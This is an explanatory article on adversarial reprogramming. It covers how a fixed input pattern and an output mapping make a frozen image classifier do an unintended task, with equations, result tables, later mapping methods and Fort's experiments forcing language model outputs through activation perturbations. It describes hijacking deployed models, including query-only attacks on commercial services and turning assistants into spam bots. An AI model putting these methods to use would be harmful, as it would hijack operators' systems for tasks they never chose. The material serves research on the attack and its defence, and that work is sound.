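# Why neural networks can be reprogrammed through their inputs, and when this fails

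## What adversarial reprogramming is

Adversarial reprogramming adds one fixed pattern to every input of a trained neural network to make it do a task it wasn't trained for. The network's weights do not change. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein introduced the method at Google Brain in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018). In their first demonstration, they got networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories to count squares.

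The fixed pattern is called a program, and the network that receives it is called the frozen network. The network's original task is sorting photographs, and its new task is counting squares.

### Classifiers, loss and gradients

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and computes one score for each label on a fixed list. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and outputs the label with the highest probability. The classifiers that Elsayed and colleagues attacked all use the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

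The network computes the scores from the pixels through many layers of arithmetic. This arithmetic is determined by the weights, which are usually millions of numbers. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps over many examples to reduce a measure of error called the loss. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 6.9 when that probability is 0.001, 0.7 when it is 0.5, and 0.01 when it is 0.99.

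The gradient of the loss gives, for each adjustable number, how much the loss changes when that number changes slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again, and repeats. Anyone who has the weights can also carry this calculation one step further back, to the pixels. The result is the input gradient, which shows how the loss on one image changes as each input value changes.

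### Perturbations, and one perturbation for every image

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a network mislabel it. Attackers commonly find it with the input gradient, and normally compute a new one for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single small vector v can change a network's label for most images when added to them. The algorithm for finding v goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current v fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that does, then brings v back within the size limit. With a limit of 10 on the change to any pixel value (the largest value in an average image is about 250), the vectors changed the labels of 78% to 94% of ImageNet images not used in the search, depending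 on which of six networks was attacked.

A program is universal in the same sense, since the same program is applied to every input, but its task is much harder. A universal perturbation succeeds whenever it changes the label, whatever the new label is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that in one network, GoogLeNet, most of the perturbed images ended up with one of a few dominant labels. A program with that effect would be useless, because an image of three squares and an image of ten squares must produce different outputs. The attacker also doesn't know the right output for a new image in advance, which is why they need the network.

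The other difference is size. Elsayed and colleagues did not limit how visible a program could be, except by keeping its values within the range of ordinary pixels.

### Counting squares with a photograph classifier

Each image for the new task is 36 × 36 pixels and contains between 1 and 10 white squares with black borders, each at one of 16 possible positions. The classifier takes a 299 × 299 image, so the attacker places the small image in the middle of a large one and fills the surrounding area with the program, which looks like a wide, noisy picture frame.

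In symbols, the program is

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W is a grid of adjustable numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel of the large image. M is a mask of the same shape, with 0 in the central region where the small image goes and 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each number in W by the number at the same place in M. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1, which is how the classifiers' images are scaled. In the centre, W ⊙ M is 0 and tanh(0) is 0, so the program doesn't change the small image. Elsayed and colleagues note that the mask is optional and that they used it only to make the pictures easier to interpret.

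What goes into the classifier is then

X_adv = X̃ + P

where X̃ is the large image with the small one in its centre and nothing around it. The frame is 299 × 299 pixels less the central 36 × 36, in three colours, which comes to 264,315 adjustable values. All of them stay the same from one counting image to the next.

The classifier can still output only ImageNet labels, so the attacker also needs an output mapping, a rule that translates ImageNet labels into labels of the new task. Elsayed and colleagues used a crude one, in which the first ten ImageNet labels stand for the numbers 1 to 10. In the order listed on Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k* page, those labels begin with tench, goldfish and great white shark, and the tenth is ostrich. An output of "great white shark" therefore means three squares, and "ostrich" means ten. The pairing is arbitrary, and nobody adjusted it afterwards to suit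 the network.

That leaves the values of W. For a counting image whose correct answer is y, the loss is

−log Pr(ImageNet label for y | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the ordinary classifier loss, with the mapped label in place of the correct one. For an image of three squares, it is low when the classifier gives "great white shark" a high probability, which leaves little for the other 999 labels, including the 990 that mean nothing in the new task. The second term is the sum of the squares of all the values in W, multiplied by a small constant λ (0.01 for counting). It discourages extreme values, which reduces overfitting to quirks of the training images that do not carry over to new ones.

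Elsayed and colleagues minimise this loss over W alone. In each step the computer builds a batch of framed images, runs them through the classifier, and carries the gradient back through all the layers to the pixels of the frame and from there to W. It then changes W a little and leaves every weight where it was. For one image, the chain rule gives the gradient of the first term as

∂loss/∂W = M ⊙ (1 − P²) ⊙ ∂loss/∂X_adv

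The last factor is the input gradient. All the images in a batch share one W, so the update follows the average of their input gradients, and a change to the frame that helps with images of three squares may well hurt with images of seven. The search took 100,000 steps for five of the six networks and 60,000 for the other.

Once the search is over, the attacker needs almost no computing to use the program, because the classifier does nearly all of it. The attacker stores one frame, pastes it around each new image, sends the result to the classifier and looks up the label it returns.

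### How well it worked

The six networks were well-known convolutional designs, three from the Inception family and three from the ResNet family. Elsayed and colleagues downloaded them with their ImageNet weights from a public library, TensorFlow-Slim. They tested counting and two standard ten-class data sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of things such as aeroplanes and cats). Each combination of network and task had its own program. The table gives the reprogramming accuracy, which is the share of new-task test inputs classified correctly with the program and the output mapping in place. Guessing would score about 10% on each task.

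| Frozen network | Counting squares | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93% | 97.53% | 69.11% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.46% | 66.83% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94% | 97.44% | 67.19% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63% | 95.34% | 62.10% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43% | 96.64% | 63.01% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66% | 94.96% | 58.58% |

The counting figures are a little less impressive than they look. With 1 to 10 squares in 16 positions, only 58,650 different images exist, and Elsayed and colleagues drew 100,000 for the test. Training used millions, so if the same generator produced them, it almost certainly included every possible image many times. A frame that gets them all right has still solved the task, but the result doesn't show how the frame would do on inputs outside the training set.

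MNIST is the better evidence because its test digits are separate from its training digits. Accuracy on the two differed by less than one percentage point for every network. A score of 95 per cent or more is unremarkable for a purpose-built digit classifier, but these networks had learned to tell apart fish, birds and household objects, and Elsayed and colleagues had optimised only a border.

Reprogramming worked much less well on CIFAR-10. The paper describes the accuracy as moderate, and about what a fully connected network achieves on the same photographs. Each of the three Inception networks beat all three ResNets by almost four percentage points or more, though six networks are too few to show why.

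### How it differs from fine-tuning

The usual way to give a trained network a new task is fine-tuning, which continues training on examples of the new task and changes some or all of the weights. A variant that takes less computation keeps most of the network unchanged and trains a new final layer. Both are forms of transfer learning, which reuses what a network learned on one task for another.

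Reprogramming adjusts the data instead of the model's weights. In *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, a survey of methods that leave the weights unchanged, Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe this as reshaping the task to fit the model, the reverse of fine-tuning. The number of values to learn therefore depends mainly on the size of the input and output, and hardly at all on the size of the network. A network ten times as large with the same 299 × 299 input would still need a frame of 264,315 values.

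A more important consequence for security is that reprogramming, unlike fine-tuning, leaves the network unchanged. The network still gives its usual answers to ordinary photographs, and an operator who checked its weights for tampering would find nothing.

The restriction also makes the attacker's task harder. Fine-tuning can change how the network processes an image at any layer, but the attacker can only choose what surrounds the image and must use the same surroundings for every image.

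### What the attacker needs, and what they might want

Elsayed and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all of the network's weights, since the search for W depends on gradients that run through every layer. The attacker cannot change the weights, and instead studies a copy of the network and then attacks a running one only through its inputs.

Later work weakened this assumption. According to *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), an attacker who can only query a network and see its outputs can also reprogram it. In the usual method, described in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026), the program still has the form tanh(W ⊙ M), but the attacker finds W by zeroth-order optimisation, which uses the network's outputs instead of computing gradients through its layers.

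The misuse that Elsayed and colleagues feared most directly was theft of computing resources. In their example, an attacker sends captchas (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) inside a suitable frame to a cloud photo service that runs an image classifier, then uses the answers to open spam accounts. The researchers also worried that attackers might turn AI assistants into spies or spam bots, or use a company's model for work that the company's ethical rules forbid. All of these are forms of hijacking, which means making a deployed model perform a task that its operator did not choose. The researchers compared hijacking with parasitic computing, in which someone uses ordinary network messages to trick other machines into solving a problem, and with "weird machines", where carefully built inputs make a computer run an intruder's code. Their own attack runs only inside the neural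 network and gives no access to the computer that hosts it.

The 2018 experiments were less serious than the abuses people fear. A few lines of ordinary code can count squares, so nobody needs to hijack a classifier to do it. An attacker who already has the weights could also fine-tune a private copy and probably get better accuracy, so hijacking offers only free computing and perhaps some cover. The experiments do show that the attack is possible, on six networks whose designers had not planned for it.

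Much of the later research involves no attacker. Researchers use the same technique, under the name "model reprogramming", to adapt models that they cannot or do not want to retrain. They have applied it to text, time series and protein sequences as well as images.

### The question Elsayed and colleagues left open

Elsayed and colleagues gave two possible reasons why accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached only 59% to 69%, but said they could not tell which was correct. They also could not tell which reason explained the results for networks with random weights, most of which did far worse on the digit task.

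The first possibility is that programs are too limited in what they can express, so no setting of W turns the frozen network into a good classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. The second is that good programs exist but gradient descent does not reach them, even in the 300,000 steps that these runs took. A failed search is not enough to distinguish between the two unless somebody can show by other means how well the best possible program would have done. Finding one working program, however, proves that such programs exist for that network and task.

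Lack of training data probably does not explain the low accuracy. The programs reached only 60% to 73% accuracy even on the CIFAR-10 images they were optimised on, at most about four points above their test accuracy.

The output mapping is a more plausible cause of the low accuracy. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) compares mappings on a frozen ResNet-18 with a frame around each image. With a random assignment of ImageNet labels to CIFAR-10 classes and 200 rounds of training for the frame, accuracy is 63.0%, within the range that Elsayed and colleagues had found. With a mapping that weighs all 1,000 of the network's outputs, fitted to the labelled training images in a single pass, accuracy is 86.2%, even though the frame stays at its starting values. Training the frame for 20 rounds after that does not improve accuracy. Much of the missing accuracy thus seems to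 have been recoverable from the network's outputs, but not by a mapping that uses only ten labels. This does not fully answer the original question, because a fitted mapping of that size acts much like a new final layer and the result comes from a different network, but it suggests that a poor score may reflect the mapping as much as the program.

Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, put part of the problem into exact terms. Let R be the error rate of the program and mapping that somebody actually found, R_best the lowest error rate that any allowed program and mapping could reach with this frozen network, and R* the lowest that any classifier whatever could reach. Then

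R − R* = (R − R_best) + (R_best − R*)

The second bracket is the limit on expression, which neither more data nor more searching can reduce. The first bracket is what the attacker loses by having finite data and an imperfect search. For networks that reveal only their top label, Ye, Chen and Liu prove an upper bound on the first bracket. The bound accounts for the imperfect search with a term η, which measures how far the chosen program and mapping fall short of the best fit to the training examples. They take η as given. In their experiments they make it zero by using families of programs and mappings small enough to search exactly. They leave to future work how training closes the gap when an exact search is impossible, as with a frame of 264,315 values.

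## How a fixed input pattern and an output mapping change what a frozen network computes

A program is the same for every input, so in a linear model it can only shift every output by the same amount. Elsayed and colleagues concluded from this that reprogramming has to exploit the nonlinear parts of a network.

### Why a program cannot give a linear model a new task

A linear model multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose its input consists of an image x with a program θ beside it, and split the weights to match, into vₓ and v_θ. The output is

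vₓ·x + v_θ·θ

where the dot means multiplying the values in pairs and adding up the products. The second term doesn't involve the image, so it is the same number every time. The attacker chooses that number by choosing θ. How the model weighs the image depends on vₓ alone, and θ has no effect on vₓ. A program that lies on top of the image runs into the same problem, because v·(x + p) = v·x + v·p.

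A linear classifier with 1,000 labels has a separate set of weights for each label, so the program adds a separate constant to each score. The comparison between two labels a and b then depends on

(v_a − v_b)·x + c

and the attacker controls only c. If c is large enough, label a beats label b on every image. A smaller c moves the point at which the model switches from one label to the other. Either way, the model still ranks images along the direction v_a − v_b that it got from its original training. If that direction has nothing to do with the number of squares in a picture, no frame will make the model count them.

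Ordinary adversarial perturbations don't face this obstacle, because they only have to raise the score of some wrong label, and a constant can do that. As Elsayed and colleagues point out, this is why attacks that treat a deep network as linear still produce high error rates. A constant that favours one label would even serve as a universal perturbation, which fits the few dominant labels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw.

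A program can also greatly lower a linear model's loss without making the model any better at the new task. Suppose a classifier spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 labels, giving a loss of 6.9. A program that raises the scores of the ten mapped labels by the same large amount lowers the loss to about 2.3, the negative logarithm of 1/10, but accuracy stays at 10% because the ten labels remain tied. *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021) approximates the loss as a linear function of the program and uses gradient alignment (how far the input gradients of different examples agree) to predict how much the loss will fall. Some of that fall can come from raising the mapped labels equally, which doesn't improve accuracy.

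### How a program switches units on and off

Deep networks are not linear, because between the weighted sums they apply simple nonlinear functions. The most common is ReLU, which returns a number unchanged if it is positive and returns 0 otherwise. A unit in the first layer of such a network computes

ReLU(w·x + b)

where w holds the unit's weights and b is a constant called its bias. With a program p added to the input, the unit computes

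ReLU(w·(x + p) + b) = ReLU(w·x + (b + w·p))

The program has the same effect as adding w·p to the unit's bias, and Elsayed and colleagues describe it as equivalent to a first-layer bias. As in the linear model, w·p is a constant, but here it is inside the ReLU, so it affects which images turn the unit on. A unit that is off passes on no information about the image, so by shifting the biases, a program changes which of the network's fixed weights take part in the calculation for a given image.

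Two units are enough to show this. Let the frozen network take two numbers, apply ReLU to each and add the results. The new task has only two possible inputs, x = +1 and x = −1, and the attacker presents x to the network as the pair (x, −x) with a program (p₁, p₂) added. The output is

N(x) = ReLU(x + p₁) + ReLU(−x + p₂)

| Program (p₁, p₂) | Output for x = +1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
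| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 10 |

Without a program, the network returns 1 for both +1 and −1, so its output doesn't distinguish them. Without changing any weights, the program (0, −1) silences the second unit, which responds to −1, so the network detects +1. The program (−1, 0) silences the first unit instead, so the same network detects −1.

Without the ReLUs, the output is (x + p₁) + (−x + p₂) = p₁ + p₂ for every x. The output is also p₁ + p₂ in the last row of the table, even with the ReLUs, because the program (5, 5) is so large that both units are on for both inputs. A useful program has to bring some units close enough to their thresholds that different images fall on different sides.

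*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) uses the same trick on a network with at most as many units as input values. The network has one layer of k ReLU units with random weights and outputs the sum of a_j ReLU(w_j·x), where a_j is unit j's output weight. The new task is to give a positive output for noisy copies of a pattern φ and a negative output for noisy copies of −φ. Unit j is helpful if a_j and w_j·φ have the same sign, because it then either responds to φ and raises the output or responds to −φ and lowers it. The other units change the output in the wrong direction. Because the weights are random, each unit has an even chance of being helpful, so the two groups roughly cancel out.

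Englert and Lazić's program leaves the bias of every helpful unit at 0 and gives every unhelpful unit the same negative bias, −√(d/m), where d is the number of input values and m the number of unhelpful units. The helpful units then outweigh the others. Finding the program p requires solving w_j·p = (desired bias of unit j) for all k units at once, which is k equations in d unknowns. A solution exists with probability 1 as long as k is no greater than d. If k is greater than d, an attacker can't in general set every bias separately.

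A frame around a small image has a less direct effect. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, normally with one bias for all positions, and a program in effect gives each position its own bias. But the frame changes the first layer's response only where the filter's window touches the frame, so over the middle of the small image that layer responds exactly as it would with no program. The frame affects the middle only in later layers, where each unit combines a wider region and so takes in numbers from both the frame and the image. For such a unit, the frame's contribution is again roughly a constant inside a ReLU.

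### Ways to read the outputs

The attacker can choose what the network's outputs mean, instead of keeping their original meanings or assigning new ones arbitrarily. This choice, like the input pattern, affects what the whole system computes.

All the common mappings fit one formula. Write f_s(x) for the frozen network's output for original label s, and give every pair of an original label s and a new label t a weight ω(s, t). The score for the new label t is then

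Σ_s f_s(x) ω(s, t)

For a network with 1,000 labels and a new task with ten, ω is a table with 1,000 rows and ten columns, and mapping methods differ in how its entries are set.

Elsayed and colleagues used a fixed mapping with a single 1 in each column and 0 everywhere else. It uses no data, and later papers call it random label mapping. Their definition also allowed several ImageNet labels to stand for one new label, and Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) applied this many-to-one mapping to medical images in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*. In one of their examples, the score for autism is the average of the network's probabilities for tench, goldfish and hammerhead. They assigned five ImageNet labels to each new label in the autism task, and ten in the tasks of grading diabetic eye disease and identifying types of skin lesion. Accuracy rose as they assigned more ImageNet labels to each new label.

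Tsai and colleagues also replaced random label assignment with a frequency-based mapping. The method runs the new task's training images through the frozen network without a program, counts how often each ImageNet label is the top prediction for each class, and then assigns each class the labels it produced most often. Compared with random assignment of the same kind, this added roughly 3 to 5 percentage points of test accuracy on the three medical tasks, both for an attacker with the weights and for one who could only query the network. When Tsai and colleagues reprogrammed commercial image services, which charged for each query, they went back to random mapping to save queries.

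A count made before training can become outdated because the program changes the network's outputs. In *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2022) repeated the count after training a program to classify 102 kinds of flower, and for many flowers a different ImageNet label was now the most frequent. They therefore used an iterative mapping, which alternates two steps in each pass through the training data. It recounts the labels with the current program in place and reassigns them, and then gradient descent improves the program for the new assignment. The assignments change a lot in the early passes and settle later. Many of the final pairs make some visual sense, such as spear thistle with cardoon, a thistle-like plant, and marigold with orange.

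An iterative mapping still allows each new label only one original label, which leads to conflicts. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*, give an example from CIFAR-10, where "moving van" is the best ImageNet label for automobiles but the procedure has already given it to trucks. They instead fill in the whole table of original and new labels with estimated probabilities. Suppose the training set has three images of dogs and one of a cat, and the network labels the dogs cocker spaniel, cocker spaniel and English springer and the cat Egyptian cat. A one-to-one mapping pairs dog with cocker spaniel and ignores the springer output. The Bayesian mapping calculates, for each original label, what share of the images that received it belong to each new class. Every image labelled cocker spaniel or springer was a dog, so after scaling each new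 class's column to add up to 1, both labels have a weight of ½ for dog.

In practice, Cai and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator so that a label that came up once by chance doesn't get full weight, and they recompute the table in every pass. In a refined version, listed as "Bayesian, top K" in the table below, they count the probabilities of the network's few most likely labels instead of only the most likely one.

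The last option is to train every entry of ω by gradient descent together with the program. This makes ω a linear layer on top of the network, with 102,000 weights for 102 flower classes.

### How much each mapping adds

Cai and colleagues compared all of these except the many-to-one version on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, with a frame around each image and twelve data sets as new tasks. The table shows test accuracy in per cent on some of those data sets and the average over all twelve. The last column, from Chen and colleagues, uses no program. It shows the results of a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the features the frozen network computes just before its final layer.

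| New task (classes) | Random | Frequency | Iterative | Bayesian | Bayesian, top K | Trained layer | Linear probe, no program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 63.0 | 65.7 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 | 85.9 |
| Street-view digits (10) | 73.5 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 82.1 | 65.0 |
| Cat and dog breeds (37) | 9.3 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 70.6 | 73.0 | 87.2 |
| Traffic signs (43) | 46.1 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 63.1 | 77.4 |
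| Flowers (102) | 11.0 | 20.0 | 27.9 | 44.4 | 50.1 | 76.7 | 88.0 |
| Average of 12 tasks | 27.2 | 37.2 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 67.9 |

The random, frequency and iterative columns in Cai and colleagues' table are identical to the figures Chen and colleagues published earlier, so the table doesn't independently confirm them. Each run also trained its own frame to suit its mapping, so the columns share a kind of program but use different frames.

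On average, switching from a random to a frequency-based mapping adds 10 points of accuracy, iteration adds another 3.4, the Bayesian table 4.7 and its refinement 1.4. Nearly half of the 10 points come from one data set, the cat and dog breeds. ImageNet has many of the same breeds among its labels, so the frozen network often identifies the breed correctly without any reprogramming. A random mapping discards that answer, so the frame has to make the network output an arbitrary label for beagles, and it mostly fails.

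On the two ten-class tasks, the mappings that need no gradient training have accuracies within four points of one another, so the crude mapping used by Elsayed and colleagues lost little compared with the others. CIFAR-10 accuracy rises clearly only when the mapping is a trained layer, reaching 72.1%.

The methods rank in the same order on a larger network, a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram photographs. Average accuracy is 47.6% for frequency mapping, 50.0% for iterative mapping, 53.2% and 53.8% for the Bayesian versions, and 71.9% for the trained layer. Cai and colleagues also prove that a probabilistic mapping is at least as accurate as a one-to-one mapping. The measurements are better evidence for this, because the proof covers only two labels on each side and needs assumptions under which the one-to-one rule fits the data poorly.

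When Cai and colleagues computed the table for the Bayesian mapping only once instead of iteratively, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 44.6% on traffic signs and from 74.5% to 64.6% on street-view digits, but by less than two points on cat and dog breeds. They attribute the larger drops to how little road signs and house numbers look like ImageNet photographs. The program has to change the network's outputs more for these tasks, so a mapping that fits the outputs at the start soon stops fitting them.

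Zheng and colleagues seem to disagree about the importance of the mapping. Across fourteen tasks, they found that the loss before any program is added, which is low when the network already tends to give new images their mapped labels, played no significant role in reprogramming accuracy. They attribute this to the old and new images usually having so little in common that this loss is high anyway. But the two findings can both be true, because Zheng and colleagues compared different tasks and networks, each with its class mapping set in advance, whereas Chen and colleagues changed the mapping while keeping the task and network the same.

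Some networks have no fixed list of labels to map. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, scores how well an image matches any piece of text, so the attacker can supply the names of the new classes. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* notes that such a model may need no explicit output mapping. The wording of the text still affects accuracy. Chen and colleagues combined each class name with 81 sentence templates and used their iterative method to choose among the results. On the flower data set, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the standard phrase "This is a photo of a ..." to 83.7%, and the method often chose "a close-up photo of a ...". The gain was less than 1.5 points on eight of the eleven data sets they tested.

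### How much of the accuracy comes from the program

A good output mapping can produce a good score without the program. In principle, this can happen even with a linear model, where a program is useless, because a trained layer on top of 1,000 linear outputs is a new linear classifier and may do quite well on an easy task. High reprogramming accuracy with a trained or fitted mapping therefore doesn't by itself show how much the program contributed. The natural baseline is the linear probe in the last column of the table.

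The probe outperforms the program on most tasks. It averages 67.9% on the twelve data sets, 21 points above the best mapping that needs no gradient training and 11.6 points above a program combined with a trained layer. The trained layer takes the network's 1,000 outputs as input and the probe takes 512 features, but this difference is unlikely to explain the gap, because the outputs are weighted sums of those features and should carry nearly all the same information.

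The frame probably lowers accuracy somewhat, because it takes up space that the image could use. Cai and colleagues tried laying the program over an enlarged image instead of around a small one. This raised accuracy on traffic signs from 52.0% to 76.8% with iterative mapping, and raised the trained layer's average from 56.3% to 60.8%, which is still below the probe. Chen and colleagues also found that enlarging small images helped on four data sets, but left this out of their main results to keep the comparison with earlier work simple. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues got 86.2% with a fitted mapping and an untrained frame, almost exactly what the probe achieves.

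On street-view digits, by contrast, a frame with a random mapping reaches 73.5% and the probe only 65.0%. The random mapping was not fitted, so the program must be responsible for the higher accuracy. It must also have changed the features, because the probe, a linear classifier trained on the unchanged features, was less accurate. On the larger ResNeXt the gap is wider, with 81.4% for iterative mapping and 51.0% for the probe. The argument about units switching on and off predicts this advantage when the network's existing features fit a task poorly. Full fine-tuning still does much better, at about 97% on both networks.

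The program also beats the probe on ABIDE, a data set of brain scans from people with and without autism. With a ResNet-18, iterative mapping reaches 76.9%, the probe 65.4% and full fine-tuning 60.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data, since a method with few adjustable values is less likely to overfit. Tsai and colleagues had earlier reported an even bigger advantage on the same task with a ResNet-50, 73.0% for reprogramming against 52.9% for fine-tuning. But when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ABIDE, they got 70.2%, against 63.5% to 64.4% for reprogramming it. The two groups' results differ about twice as much for fine-tuning as for reprogramming, so the size of the advantage in the earlier paper depends at least as much on how well its fine-tuning worked as on how well its reprogramming did.

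Tsai and colleagues' attack on a commercial service better isolates the program's contribution, because the output mapping could add very little. The service, run by Clarifai, reported only whether an image was safe for work, so there were only two ways to pair its outputs with the autism task's two classes. After about 24,000 queries, costing $23.20, the reprogrammed service classified 65.7% of the test scans correctly. Always guessing the larger group would have scored about 51%. With 104 test scans, the margin of error is about plus or minus nine points, so the advantage is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

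## How much control the input gives

A program works by moving units across their thresholds, so the more input values an attacker can set, the more units they should be able to move separately. Image classifiers leave plenty of room for this. With an MNIST digit in the middle of Inception V3's input, the attacker can choose

299 × 299 × 3 − 28 × 28 × 3 = 265,851

values. A linear classifier trained directly on the digits has only 7,850 weights.

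Elsayed and colleagues also argue from depth, drawing on 2016 work by Raghu and others. As an input moves along a straight line, the number of different output patterns the network produces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, depending on the network's settings. In a ReLU network, each layer bends the line wherever a unit switches on or off, and the next layer bends the resulting pieces again. If every layer cut each piece into three, ten layers would turn one line into 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pieces.

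Both arguments show that the attacker has many options, but not that any of them is useful. A linear model with the same input also has 265,851 free values, and no setting of them makes it perform a new task. Raghu's line follows a single input as it changes, but one program has to produce the right output for every image.

The number of free values has a clearer role in the linear approximation of the loss by Zheng and colleagues. Let g be the average input gradient over the new task's images, with zeros wherever the mask forbids changes. If every program value must lie between −1 and 1, the best choice is −1 where g is positive and +1 where it is negative. The loss then falls by

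|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|

Each free value contributes one term to the sum, so the fall in loss is proportional to the number of free values, d, as long as the typical gradient entry stays the same size. This assumption is plausible for a wider frame on the same network, but less safe for a network with a larger input, where each pixel may matter less. If the program's values must stay within ±ε, the whole sum shrinks in proportion to ε.

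### Smaller and fainter programs

Zheng and colleagues also tested the effect of size directly by confining the program to a square 224, 128 or 64 pixels wide. They reprogrammed two ImageNet networks to read MNIST digits and handwritten Chinese digits. The table gives reprogramming accuracy, with the number of free values for the MNIST task.

| Side of square | Free values (MNIST) | AlexNet, MNIST | EfficientNet, MNIST | AlexNet, Chinese | EfficientNet, Chinese |
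|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 148,176 | 90.1% | 90.6% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| 128 | 46,800 | 84.6% | 84.0% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| 64 | 9,936 | 76.5% | 70.6% | 88.4% | 89.9% |

The smallest program has 93% fewer free values than the largest. With the smallest program, accuracy on MNIST is 13.6 points lower for AlexNet and 20 points lower for EfficientNet, and accuracy on the Chinese digits is 8 to 9 points lower for each network. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

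Zheng and colleagues conclude that input size has a much more marginal role than gradient alignment. "Marginal" is a little strong, since changing the size tripled EfficientNet's errors on MNIST, but size clearly isn't the main factor. Accuracy on their fourteen main tasks ranged from 9% to 98%, even though all of them used a 224 × 224 input.

Elsayed and colleagues ran similar tests on Inception V3 with MNIST. A very small program still worked, with lower accuracy, and so did a nearly invisible one whose values they limited to a small percentage of the pixel range. In their most elaborate version, they also hid the digit by scattering its pixels across the image in a fixed order. They then scaled digit and program down together and added the result to an ImageNet photograph, using the same photograph for every digit. The network still classified the digits, though less accurately, while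 a person would see only the photograph.

### How many images one pattern can steer

The strictest test of control is to demand arbitrary outputs. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, assigned each of a set of CIFAR-10 images a random ImageNet label and optimised a single perturbation to make a ResNet-50 give every image its assigned label. For batches of up to about 160 images at 224 × 224 pixels, 200 optimisation steps were enough to get every label right. With larger batches, more images received their assigned labels in total, but some did not, and Fort suspects that the optimisation favoured the easier images.

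He also varied the number of free values on the same network by adding the perturbation to a smaller version of the images and then enlarging the result. Higher resolution let him steer more images, but judging by eye, the number grew only with the logarithm of the image's width. Each doubling of the width quadrupled the free values but added a roughly constant number of images. This is much slower than the proportional growth in the linear formula, although that formula describes the loss, not the number of images steered.

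Fort explains the result with a toy model that counts regions instead of values. He imagines that each image has N regions around it in which the network confidently gives some label, and that the labels found around different images are unrelated. A random perturbation then gives one image its assigned label with probability 1/C, where C is the number of labels, and gives all n images theirs with probability (1/C)ⁿ. A suitable perturbation should exist as long as N(1/C)ⁿ is at least 1, so the largest possible n is about

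log N / log C

Steering 100 images among 1,000 labels would need N to be about 10³⁰⁰. That figure holds only if the images are unrelated, but in a real task, images of the same digit tend to move together.

Fort could steer images of random noise as easily as photographs. He could also steer more images with a network trained on randomly shuffled CIFAR-10 labels than with one trained on the real labels. So being easy to steer towards arbitrary labels is not evidence that a network has learned anything useful for a new task.

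### The same measurement on language models

Language models allow a cleaner test, because the experimenter can make the output as long as they like. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector of d numbers called its activations. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, optimised a perturbation to the activations of the first a tokens and measured the longest string of random tokens that he could force the model to produce in half of his attempts. The length t_max followed the rule

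t_max = κ · f · a / n

where f is the fraction of each vector that the perturbation may change, n is the number of different texts that the same perturbation must steer at once, each to its own target, and κ is a constant for each model.

| Model | Weights | d | κ (output tokens per attacked token) | Activation values per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
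| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 |
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.2 |

Between the smallest and largest Pythia models, the number of weights grows 40-fold, d five-fold and κ a little over four-fold. Control over the output therefore follows the size of the vector that the attacker can change much more closely than it follows the size of the model. But κ differs by a factor of three among the three models with d = 2,048, so something in their training or design must also affect it.

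Fort also measured control in bits. Each activation is a 16-bit number, and specifying one of about 50,000 tokens takes nearly 16 bits, so the last column is also roughly the number of input bits the attacker must control to fix one output bit. An attacker who can only replace tokens has far less control over the output. On the smallest Pythia model, Fort needed about eight chosen tokens to fix one output token, but only a twenty-fourth of one token's activations. In bits, the difference is much smaller and tokens need fewer, about 8 input bits per output bit compared with 22 for activations.

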